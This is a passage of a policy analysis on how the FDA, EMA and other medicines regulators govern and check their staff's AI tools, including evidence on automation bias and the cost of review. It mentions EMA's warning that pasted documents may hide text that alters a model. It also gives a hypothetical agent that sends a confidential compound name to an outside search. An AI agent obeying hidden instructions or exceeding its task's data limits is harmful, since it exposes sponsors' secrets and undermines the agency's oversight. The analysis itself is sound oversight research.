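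Critics want the FDA to meet the standards it sets for others. Akin reported concern in the industry that Elsa might not satisfy the agency's own expectations for validation, governance and transparency. Meeting those standards would also help the FDA find failures in its tools before they affect a decision. The agency recommends the same work to companies with far smaller budgets, so it could not easily argue that the work is impractical.

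A sponsor's AI result and a summary from Elsa play different roles. The sponsor's result may be the only evidence for a claim that could earn the company billions, and the FDA may have no independent way to check it. Elsa's summary usually refers to documents that staff can open, and the FDA doesn't profit from a particular answer. The draft guidance also excludes AI that companies use for internal workflows or to draft a submission, as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. So a company can draft its application with a chatbot without a credibility plan. An equivalent exclusion for the FDA would cover much of what its staff are known to do with Elsa.

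This reply works well for a draft or summary that someone checks against the sources. It is much weaker for triage, safety-signal screening and choosing inspection sites, because staff may never look at the material the tool ranked low. The tool can have a strong influence in these uses and an error can harm patients, so the risk is high by the FDA's own measure.

It would be fairest to base oversight on how a tool is used rather than who owns it. The FDA could let reviewers use AI to draft meeting notes with few formalities, but complete all seven steps for a model that labels factories "low-risk" and publish how many bad factories it misses. Publishing totals without naming companies would protect sponsors' secrets.

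## What human oversight European and other regulators require

European medicines regulators have published non-binding advice to their staff on checking what a language model produces. The 2024 text of this advice has no rules for agents. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules probably do not apply to most work on assessing medicines.

### One review, several employers

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU usually applies to EMA, whose committee for human medicines has members from every EU country. The committee picks a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur to lead the assessment of each application, and staff at those two members' national agencies read the file and write the reports. The committee adopts an opinion, and the European Commission then issues the authorization. National agencies authorize many other medicines themselves, including a lot of generics.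 Organizations called notified bodies assess most of the riskier medical devices, so EMA's advice on AI does not cover those assessments.

A new EU medicines law will give assessors more reason to use AI, while leaving them less time to check it. HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026) reports that the law, which was published on 3 December and will apply from December 2028, cuts the scientific assessment of new medicines from 210 to 180 days.

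Because the work is divided, one tool can fall under several employers' rules. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* reports that the Swedish agency now shares its AI tool, REGULUS, with 22 medicines authorities in 20 countries. Suppose an assessor at the Danish agency uses REGULUS to check how earlier reviews handled a kidney risk. The Danish agency decides what she may enter, the Swedish agency maintains the software, and EMA's committee relies on her report. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers her use of personal data, while a separate regulation covers EMA's own staff. If REGULUS misses an important precedent, all three organizations had some chance to prevent the error, and the network's published principles don't specify which was responsible.

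### What the 2024 principles ask of staff

EMA and the Heads of Medicines Agencies (HMA), a group of the national agencies' directors, issued the main common standard, *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024). The principles apply to all staff in the network, according to EMA's *Harnessing AI in medicines regulation*.

Staff should adapt their prompts to who controls the model, because an online chatbot may store and reuse what they enter, whereas an agency can keep a model under its control on its own servers. They should also check any text they paste for personal data, trade secrets, passwords and material protected by contract or intellectual property law.

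EMA probably means that an agency may approve a model it controls for confidential files, although that check, read literally, would keep most of a confidential application out of every model. EMA lists "which LLM can be used to manipulate sensitive information" among the questions that staff may need to ask, which implies that some models can be used this way. EMA also warns that a pasted document may contain hidden text that changes the model's behavior.

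Staff should review every output for accuracy, reliability and fairness, and check more closely where an error could do more harm. EMA suggests telling the model to use only the supplied text and to quote exact sentences. An assessor can then search the source for each quotation and find an invented one in seconds, although this will not reveal omissions.

EMA also suggests asking the model to confirm its own answer. As in Lin and colleagues' tests, this should help more with copying mistakes than with misunderstandings. EMA advises staff to test any computer code a model writes, since a program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. If a model wrote most of a text, staff should "consider" disclosing that.

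The principles are vaguer about responsibility. The employee has to judge whether an output is trustworthy, and the agency should "make efforts" to ensure that staff use the models safely. They don't require anyone to sign a statement that they checked an output or to record how they checked it. Staff should report severely biased or wrong outputs to the appropriate team. In EMA's example, a model summarises a meeting about a contract dispute and presents criticism as support.

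Agencies also have a lot of freedom. EMA recommends that they "consider" defining permitted uses, training and a way to monitor risks, so an agency could decide against all three and still follow the recommendation.

General EU law is stricter about the decision itself. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice held that an authority making a complex technical judgment must examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially. If the Commission refused to authorise a medicine because of a study that a model had invented, the company could rely on both rules, but, as in the United States, it would first have to notice the error.

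### The work plan and the gaps in validation

EMA said it would update the principles regularly, according to a copy of the announcement published by IEU Monitoring (2024), but no revised version appears to have followed. The HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's *Data and AI in medicines regulation* (2026), the joint work plan to 2028, schedules a revision for the third quarter of 2027.

The same plan schedules new AI assistants for the second quarter of 2027. If both dates hold, assessors will get the assistants before the revised advice on using them. Issuing the advice first would be better, or at least providing interim instructions with each assistant.

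These assistants are part of a larger shared "AI ecosystem" for the network. In June 2026 EMA told industry associations that work on it was under way. The system would retrieve knowledge, draft and summarize texts, and help with validation and quality assurance. EMA has not published its design, test results or rules for checking its output, so it is still a plan with no documented use.

The network has also adopted a framework and an internal catalogue for sharing AI tools, both scheduled in the work plan for implementation in late 2026. The catalogue could make human checking more effective if it listed each tool's known errors. For example, if it listed an invented weakness, that REGULUS often misses scanned reports, the Danish assessor would know to search those by hand. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the catalogue lists known errors.

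In its 2025 AI Observatory report, EMA named model validation, the evaluation of explanations, audit frameworks, testing, robustness and continuous monitoring as areas that need more investment. This matters for oversight because an assessor needs to know how often a tool errs before deciding how thoroughly to check it. The statement comes from a review of EU-funded research, not from an audit that found REGULUS or Scientific Explorer deficient. The phrase "AI tools for regulatory assessment" is ambiguous. It could mean tools that regulators use to assess medicines, or methods for assessing the AI that companies use.

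Regulators know they need clearer rules on oversight. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June steering group meeting report early results from a survey of regulators and companies about future guidance on AI in drug-safety monitoring. Human oversight ranked first among the topics to address. EMA expects to consult the public on a draft of the guidance in 2027.

### No European rule for agents

The 2024 principles contain no rules for agents. They come closest when they describe virtual assistants that complete tasks such as scheduling appointments. The work plan's AI section refers to "AI assistants", and the Observatory's account of regulators' tools includes the "automation of regulatory workflows". These terms may or may not include agents.

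The principles would fit an agent badly because they assume that a person chooses the input. Suppose an assessor asks an agent whether other drugs in a class have damaged patients' kidneys. She follows the advice on prompts and enters nothing confidential, but the agent opens an unpublished study in a company's file, copies the name of an experimental compound and sends it to a literature search outside the agency.

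Reviewing the final answer would not reveal this either. A rule for agents would have to specify which files and tools an agent may use for the task, which actions need prior approval, and which parts of the log a person must read.

### The joint EMA-FDA principles

In early 2026, EMA and the FDA published ten joint principles for good AI practice. The first is that AI should be "human-centric by design", meaning its development and use should follow ethical and human-centered values. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* also lists a risk-based approach, under which validation and oversight depend on what the model does and how much harm an error could cause. Another principle requires a clear definition of the model's role.

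EMA describes the principles as broad guidance on using AI to generate and monitor evidence throughout a medicine's life. They are relevant to developers, companies applying for authorization and companies that already hold one, according to Digital Watch's *EMA and FDA set AI principles for medicine*. They do not create new legal duties for those companies, although regulators in the EU and elsewhere plan to base more detailed guidance on them. They also do not bind the regulators' own tools.

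However, regulators do some of the same kinds of work as manufacturers. If EMA used a model to look for safety signals in adverse-event reports, it would be monitoring a medicine with AI, much as the manufacturer does. The case for applying the same principles to both is strong for that use, and weaker for a tool that only finds old advice letters.

### What the EU AI Act requires of a medicines agency

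The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its detailed rules on human oversight only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is products, or their safety components, that EU law already requires to be independently assessed, such as many medical devices. The second is systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and eligibility for public benefits.

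The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include the assessment of medicines, and an assessor's search tool is not a medical device. Most tools that retrieve, summarize or draft documents for a medicines agency are therefore probably not high-risk, even when they inform decisions that affect millions of patients. The general definition in the White House memorandum on high-impact AI, however, covers AI that is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on health. The same summary tool could therefore be high-impact under the US memorandum but not high-risk under the EU Act.

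Some of an agency's other activities come closer to the list:

- AI that ranks applicants for jobs at the agency would normally be high-risk, because recruitment is a listed use.
- France's medicines agency can authorize an unapproved drug for a named patient. A lawyer could argue that AI which evaluates these requests decides a person's eligibility for healthcare, another listed use.
- Some national agencies investigate crimes such as the sale of falsified medicines. AI that evaluates the reliability of evidence in such a case could fall under law enforcement.

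Even a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if the system only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. This exception never applies to systems that profile people. Whether a summary materially influences a decision is debatable, and no court or supervisory authority appears to have ruled on a medicines agency's assessment tool.

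If the French tool were high-risk, the agency would be its "deployer", the Act's term for an organization that uses an AI system. It would have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, inform the patients concerned, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As a public body, it would also have to register the use and assess its effect on fundamental rights. The supplier would have to design the system so that the person overseeing it could understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it.

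An agency that builds a tool and puts it into service under its own name also counts as the tool's "provider" and has further duties if the tool is high-risk. The Swedish agency would presumably be the provider of REGULUS, and the Danish agency would be a deployer.

The rules for ordinary tools are lighter. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires organizations to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, and the European network began general training in early 2026. People must also be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. That would matter if an EU agency used a chatbot to give the first response to questions about clinical trial applications, an idea that medicines regulators have discussed internationally.

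Another rule requires agencies to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A summary of an agency's reasons for approving a drug might be one such text. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This gives agencies a legal reason to have people check public documents, but the rule does not cover the internal summaries that assessors read before they decide.

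The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, enforces the Act for EU bodies such as EMA. It can fine them up to €1.5 million for a prohibited use of AI and up to €750,000 for most other violations. National authorities supervise the national medicines agencies, and each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. A dispute about a shared tool could therefore involve several supervisors.

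The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. IntuitionLabs gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. At its June 2026 meeting, the steering group asked Commission staff to explain what the amendments meant for medicines regulation. In November, EMA wrote on its website that it was still developing governance for its own use of AI, in line with the Act.

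### Rules in other countries

Members of the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities agreed in October 2025 that they needed to work towards common principles for the ethical use of AI, according to EMA's Observatory report. Until those principles exist, most regulators depend on rules their governments wrote for the whole public service.

Canada's oversight requirements are among the strictest. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, including Health Canada, and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, a department must rate its impact on a four-level scale and publish the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. An incorrect drug approval can do irreversible harm, so a tool that recommended approvals could well be rated at one of these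 levels. But an official who signed an approval after reading only the tool's summary would arguably meet the requirement. It is also uncertain whether a tool that only retrieves documents counts as assisting a decision.

In Australia, by contrast, the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 lets the head of the health department arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the Act, and treats each decision as the department head's own. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), part of that department, uses automated processing to list low-risk medicines after the company certifies that they meet the conditions. The Act's term "computer programs" could cover an AI agent, although the TGA does not appear to use one in this way.

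A separate Australian government policy on AI binds the department and limits this freedom somewhat. Its second version, which took effect in December 2025, phases in duties to assess the impact of certain uses and to make someone accountable for them, but that person does not have to check every output.

The UK government's AI Playbook (2025) advises public bodies to keep "meaningful human control at the right stages". It applies to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, but it is guidance, not law, and the agency decides which stages those are. In Switzerland, the data protection act requires federal bodies to label decisions about individuals made entirely by a machine. This rule would rarely affect the medicines regulator, Swissmedic, because its product decisions concern companies.

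Singapore has the most specific advice on agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for them in January 2026. The framework recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data and setting checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. It is voluntary and covers organizations in general rather than the country's medicines regulator, but a checkpoint before any outside search would have let the assessor in the kidney example stop the agent in time.

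| Regulator and source of the rule | Tools covered | Required human check | Binding? | Agents mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US FDA: public statements | Elsa and the agentic tools | Staff review outputs before official action | No, but general rules on decisions are | Yes |
| EMA and EU national agencies: 2024 principles | Language models that staff use | Review every output, more closely where the risk is higher | No | No, only virtual assistants |
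| EMA and EU national agencies: AI Act | AI systems, with oversight duties for high-risk ones | Competent people oversee the system and can override it | Yes, for listed uses from December 2027 | Not by name, but the definition of AI can include them |
| Health Canada: Treasury Board directive | Systems that make or assist administrative decisions | A person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Yes, for federal departments | No separate check |
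| Australia's TGA: government AI policy | AI that the department uses | Someone is accountable for certain uses | Yes, for the department | No separate check |
| UK medicines regulator: AI Playbook | AI across government | Meaningful control at "the right stages" | No | No separate check |
| Singapore: framework for agents, not specific to medicines | AI agents in any organization | A person approves actions at set checkpoints | No | Yes |

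## Whether human checking catches the errors

American and European rules are both based on the assumption that a person who checks an AI output will notice if it is wrong. Neither the FDA nor the EMA appears to have published a test of that assumption.

A reviewer needs at least five things to catch an error. In the earlier pancreatitis example, an agent compared real adverse-event reports with an outdated label. To notice the mistake, the reviewer needs:

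- Access to the source: she can open both the label the agent used and the current one.
- Time: finding the current label takes a few minutes, which she may not have if three other memos are due that afternoon.
- Expertise: she knows that companies revise labels during the year.
- A reason to doubt: all fourteen citations lead to real reports, so nothing in the memo prompts her to look at the label's date.
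- Authority to reject the output: she can discard the memo and miss the deadline without her manager overruling her.

*From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in healthcare, cites recent work with a similar list of what clinicians need. They must have knowledge, spare attention, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene, so their presence alone is not enough.

### Experiments with wrong advice

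The most direct recent test took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders who did not know which physicians had received the errors scored the physicians' reasoning.

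Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case where they appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. However, a tool that is wrong half the time would not stay in normal use for long.

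Experienced doctors are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they still miss many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A newer simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that doctors with more training were much less susceptible, but it included only 20 residents.

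*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that language models may make the problem worse because their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

The experiment closest to the FDA's situation used a tool that, like Elsa, retrieves documents and cites them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians then saw the answer from CORA, an agentic retrieval system, with links to its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own answers. CORA produced the wrong answers itself; the researchers did not plant any.

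Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The difference is large, though the numbers are small and the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. A reviewer cannot detect this kind of error by confirming that a cited document exists.

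A randomized trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had more reassuring results. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. However, a pathologist can check a prediction by looking at the tissue, while a regulatory reviewer may have to search for the evidence first.

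*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that doctors wrote in real consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classification program could not reliably tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the AI's assessments. But the researchers were looking for a general change in the notes, so they would have missed a few AI mistakes that doctors had accepted.

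None of these experiments tested drug or device reviewers, and there seems to be no published experiment that did, though an agency may have run one internally. The nearest is Lopez and colleagues' study, in which a junior assessor scored adverse-event cases using the agents' reasoning, but nobody planted errors in that reasoning.

Regulators have some advantages over the physicians in Pakistan, who had about 12 minutes per case. A reviewer may have weeks, can open the file and works in a team. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and an agent's search of a hundred-thousand-page file takes far more work to verify than a diagnosis based on one page. If errors are rare, a reviewer may also check for months without finding one and gradually check less. The percentages from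 the experiments therefore can't be applied to the FDA, but it would be surprising if its reviewers didn't also defer to AI to some degree.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, requiring it anyway makes faulty tools look safe. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when the algorithm does harm.

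*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which participants read the files of criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and made a decision on each. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) quotes Green on a simpler obstacle, which is that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

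The US personnel office's opinion on AI in hiring comes close to the second flaw, because it allows an independent human review to exempt a tool from the safeguards for high-impact AI.

Green proposes that institutions, rather than individual overseers, should be the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after public review of the justification and democratic approval. For Elsa, the evidence could come from an experiment in which FDA reviewers receive summaries with planted errors.

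There are two good objections to applying Green's argument to all of the FDA's tools. First, his evidence bears more on inspection rankings and triage than on summaries with precise references, because a reviewer can look up how many patients fainted, while a judge has no way to check whether a defendant will commit a crime. Second, testing a tool before adoption, as he proposes, could be slow if the tool has hundreds of uses, and it cannot find the mistake in a particular memo.

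Later researchers have mostly tried to fix human oversight rather than replace it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026) accept that bad oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. But they think oversight can work if an agency assigns the job explicitly, trains the overseers, and gives them time, suitable software and the power to intervene. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That standard is close to Green's demand for evidence, and the FDA's promise that experts verify AI outputs does not yet meet it.

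### What a check costs and what a sample finds

The FDA's claims about time saved leave out the check. The full calculation is:

net time saved = old task time − AI time − checking time

Suppose a task used to take three eight-hour days, AI does it in six minutes, and the reviewer needs one day to check the result. The net saving is 24 − 0.1 − 8 = 15.9 hours, or about two days. This is still a large gain, but checking reduces the speedup from 240 times to about three times. If one output in five is so bad that the reviewer has to do the task by hand, that adds an average of 4.8 hours per task (a fifth of 24) and reduces the saving to 11.1 hours.

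Skipping the check would save eight more hours per task. But if the check would catch a serious error in one task out of ten, skipping it saves time only if the average error takes less than 80 hours to fix. A mistaken question to a sponsor could easily take longer than that, and the calculation doesn't include harm to patients.

Using AI can also take more time overall, even when it improves the work. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

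Reviewers can reduce checking time by checking a random sample. If a share r of the items is wrong and the reviewer checks n of them, then:

P(at least one error found) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If errors are independent and 5% of items are wrong on average, the chance that a set of 60 items contains at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. With an error rate of 1%, the chance is only about 45%.

| Share of items that are wrong | Chance that 60 checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
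|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

If a sample of 60 claims contains no errors, the error rate across the whole report could still be almost 5%. In a report with 600 claims, nearly 30 could be wrong.

The figures in the table are also correct only if the reviewer recognizes every error she looks at. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment rejected about 65% of the wrong answers that contradicted their own correct ones. At that rate, the chance of finding at least one error in 60 checks falls to 86% if 5% of the items are wrong, and to 32% if 1% are.

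### Ways to organize the check

Checking every claim against a linked source works well for copied numbers and quotations, because a direct comparison shows whether they match. It can also warn a reviewer that an answer may be wrong. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting source, CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none. But the same experiment showed that a misleading source can be persuasive, so a reviewer should also look for a source that contradicts the answer. This would also help the reviewer find some omissions, which the links never show.

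Random audits are better for measuring a tool's error rate than for correcting a document. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which staff track results across many tasks and redesign the system if necessary. One reviewer who checks 60 claims learns little about rare errors. If 50 reviewers each checked 60 claims and reported their results centrally, the FDA would have 3,000 checks, enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the error rate were 0.1%. The support for audits comes from statistics rather than from an experiment with professionals.

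In independent double review, a second person does the assessment without seeing the first's result. If each reviewer misses 40% of the errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 16% of the errors get past both. This protection weakens if both start from the same AI output, for example if the EU's rapporteur and co-rapporteur use the same tool to find precedents.

Other models can supply a cheaper second opinion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating that the researchers calculated from three other models' judgments. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval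 1.4 to 13.9).

The result suggests that a specific reason to doubt an output helps people catch errors. The researchers tested the two cues together, so it is unclear which one worked. The method could also backfire if all the models made the same mistake.

People who form a view before seeing the AI's output can still change a correct answer to a wrong one, although answering first should keep the AI's answer from becoming their starting point. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, and then saw the AI's advice. They switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Those 38 switches were about 7% of all assessments, and a larger share of those in which the AI was wrong. CORA's users also answered first and still gave up some correct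 answers.

*AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion, so the order may matter less than expected. For a regulator, the main benefit of having a reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer may be the record, since a supervisor can see when the reviewer changed her mind and ask why. But a reviewer who does the whole three-day task first saves no time, so it makes more sense to reserve this method for short questions of judgment, such as whether a drug probably caused a liver injury.

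A person can also check an agent's work at stop points between steps, before an early error affects later steps. In the pancreatitis example, the agent could have stopped after retrieving the label and displayed its date. The reviewer could then have corrected the mistake in a minute, before the agent searched two more years of reports. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that existing models of oversight assume a classifier whose output goes to a person, so they don't specify where such stops belong.

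The evidence for stop points is indirect. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an AI agent that showed its use of tools with a non-agentic reasoning model. Physicians were less likely to trust the agent's wrong outputs or distrust its correct ones. In 50 cases they rejected the agent's reasoning as circular or invented, and in 49 of these they also did not rank its final output first. They could evidently use the intermediate steps to judge the result, but the study compared completed work and did not test an agent that waited for approval. Too many stops might turn approval into a habit, so it seems best to place them where an error would spread furthest, such as at the choice of file or label.

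### Fewer people to do the checking

All these methods need staff, and the FDA has lost many. In fiscal year 2025, its drug center shrank from 6,044 employees to 4,951, and its biologics center from 1,373 to 1,149 (FDA, *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research Net Hiring Data*). The agency said it lost one-fifth of its review staff in 2025 (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*).

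Staffing has recovered slowly. In June 2026 the FDA was trying to hire about 2,200 people and had about 600 in the process of joining, according to BioSpace's *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year’s DOGE cuts*. BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* reports that by the end of September the drug center had a net gain of only 10 employees and the biologics center had a net loss of 36. An FDA spokesperson said hiring activity was up more than 260% from 2025. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November and that a lawyer who follows it did not expect the shortage to end soon.

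When staff leave, checking AI outputs may suffer first, because a manager will notice a late review immediately but may never notice a skipped check. Suppose a reviewer spends eight hours a week checking AI outputs and 32 hours on other work. If a fifth of her colleagues leave and the total workload stays the same, her other work grows by 25%, to 40 hours, and she has no time left for checking. AI would have to cut the time spent on that other work by 20% to restore the eight hours, and the additional outputs would need checking too.

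Under time pressure, the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did not abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did abandon one, their estimates were further from the truth. The FDA's loss of experienced staff may matter more. PharmaVoice reports that many managers with decades of experience took early retirement, and in the mammography experiment, experience protected readers best. The FDA has also lent staff between teams, which fills gaps, but a borrowed reviewer may not know a drug class well enough to suspect an error in an AI summary.

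The number of FDA decisions has fallen less than the number of staff. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) counted 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, down from 85 a year earlier. The FDA may have become more efficient, or its staff may have examined each application less thoroughly, but the count alone doesn't show which.

### The case for relying on AI more

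Human review is also imperfect. The FDA refused to accept Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine in February 2026, soon reversed itself, and approved the vaccine in August. That month it also approved Replimune's melanoma therapy, which it had rejected twice. New evidence can justify a reversal, but Andrew Tsai, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told BioSpace that turnover among FDA leaders inevitably makes decisions less consistent.

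Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, wants AI forecasts to inform the FDA's judgments. In a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that companies cannot predict what individual reviewers will want, so they choose cautious trial designs and accept long delays. Subjective judgment can also favor a company, as in 2021, when the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after the agency's own expert panel had voted almost unanimously against it.

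Morrison proposes three stages. First, the FDA would add forecasts to its normal reviews, such as the chance that someone dies in a trial or which side effects will appear after approval, and compare them with what happens. It would then make the forecasting tools public, so companies could see what level of risk the agency had accepted before. Finally, if the system proved reliable, a forecast could trigger a decision. For example, the FDA might automatically approve a drug if the forecast chance that its benefits are more than five times its harms is above 95%. Morrison calls this last stage a long way off and does not want the FDA to replace its usual process now.

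Chanda and colleagues' data give some support for relying more on AI. Their counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, while the physicians who used it were right in 82.6%. The physicians rejected good advice more often than they caught bad advice, so on these questions they would have scored higher by always accepting CORA's answer. *AI Consilium* similarly reports that doctors working with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone in Everett's trial.

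But those questions had known answers, and the score counted every mistake equally. A regulator often has no known answers to check against, and it cares much more about approving a dangerous drug than about misjudging a minor side effect. Forecasts of rare events also take a long time to test. If a model gives each of 500 trials a 1-in-1,000 chance of a death, the expected number of trials with a death is 0.5, or 1 if the true risk is twice as high. A single death would not show which risk is correct. And if the FDA refuses a drug, nobody learns whether the forecast of its side effects was right.

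These problems are strong reasons against automatic approval but much weaker reasons against the first stage, in which people still decide. The model's forecast could sway reviewers, as the risk score swayed Green and Chen's participants, so reviewers should record their own forecast before seeing the model's. The FDA could then compare both forecasts with the outcomes and learn how accurate its reviewers are without AI, which is also unknown.
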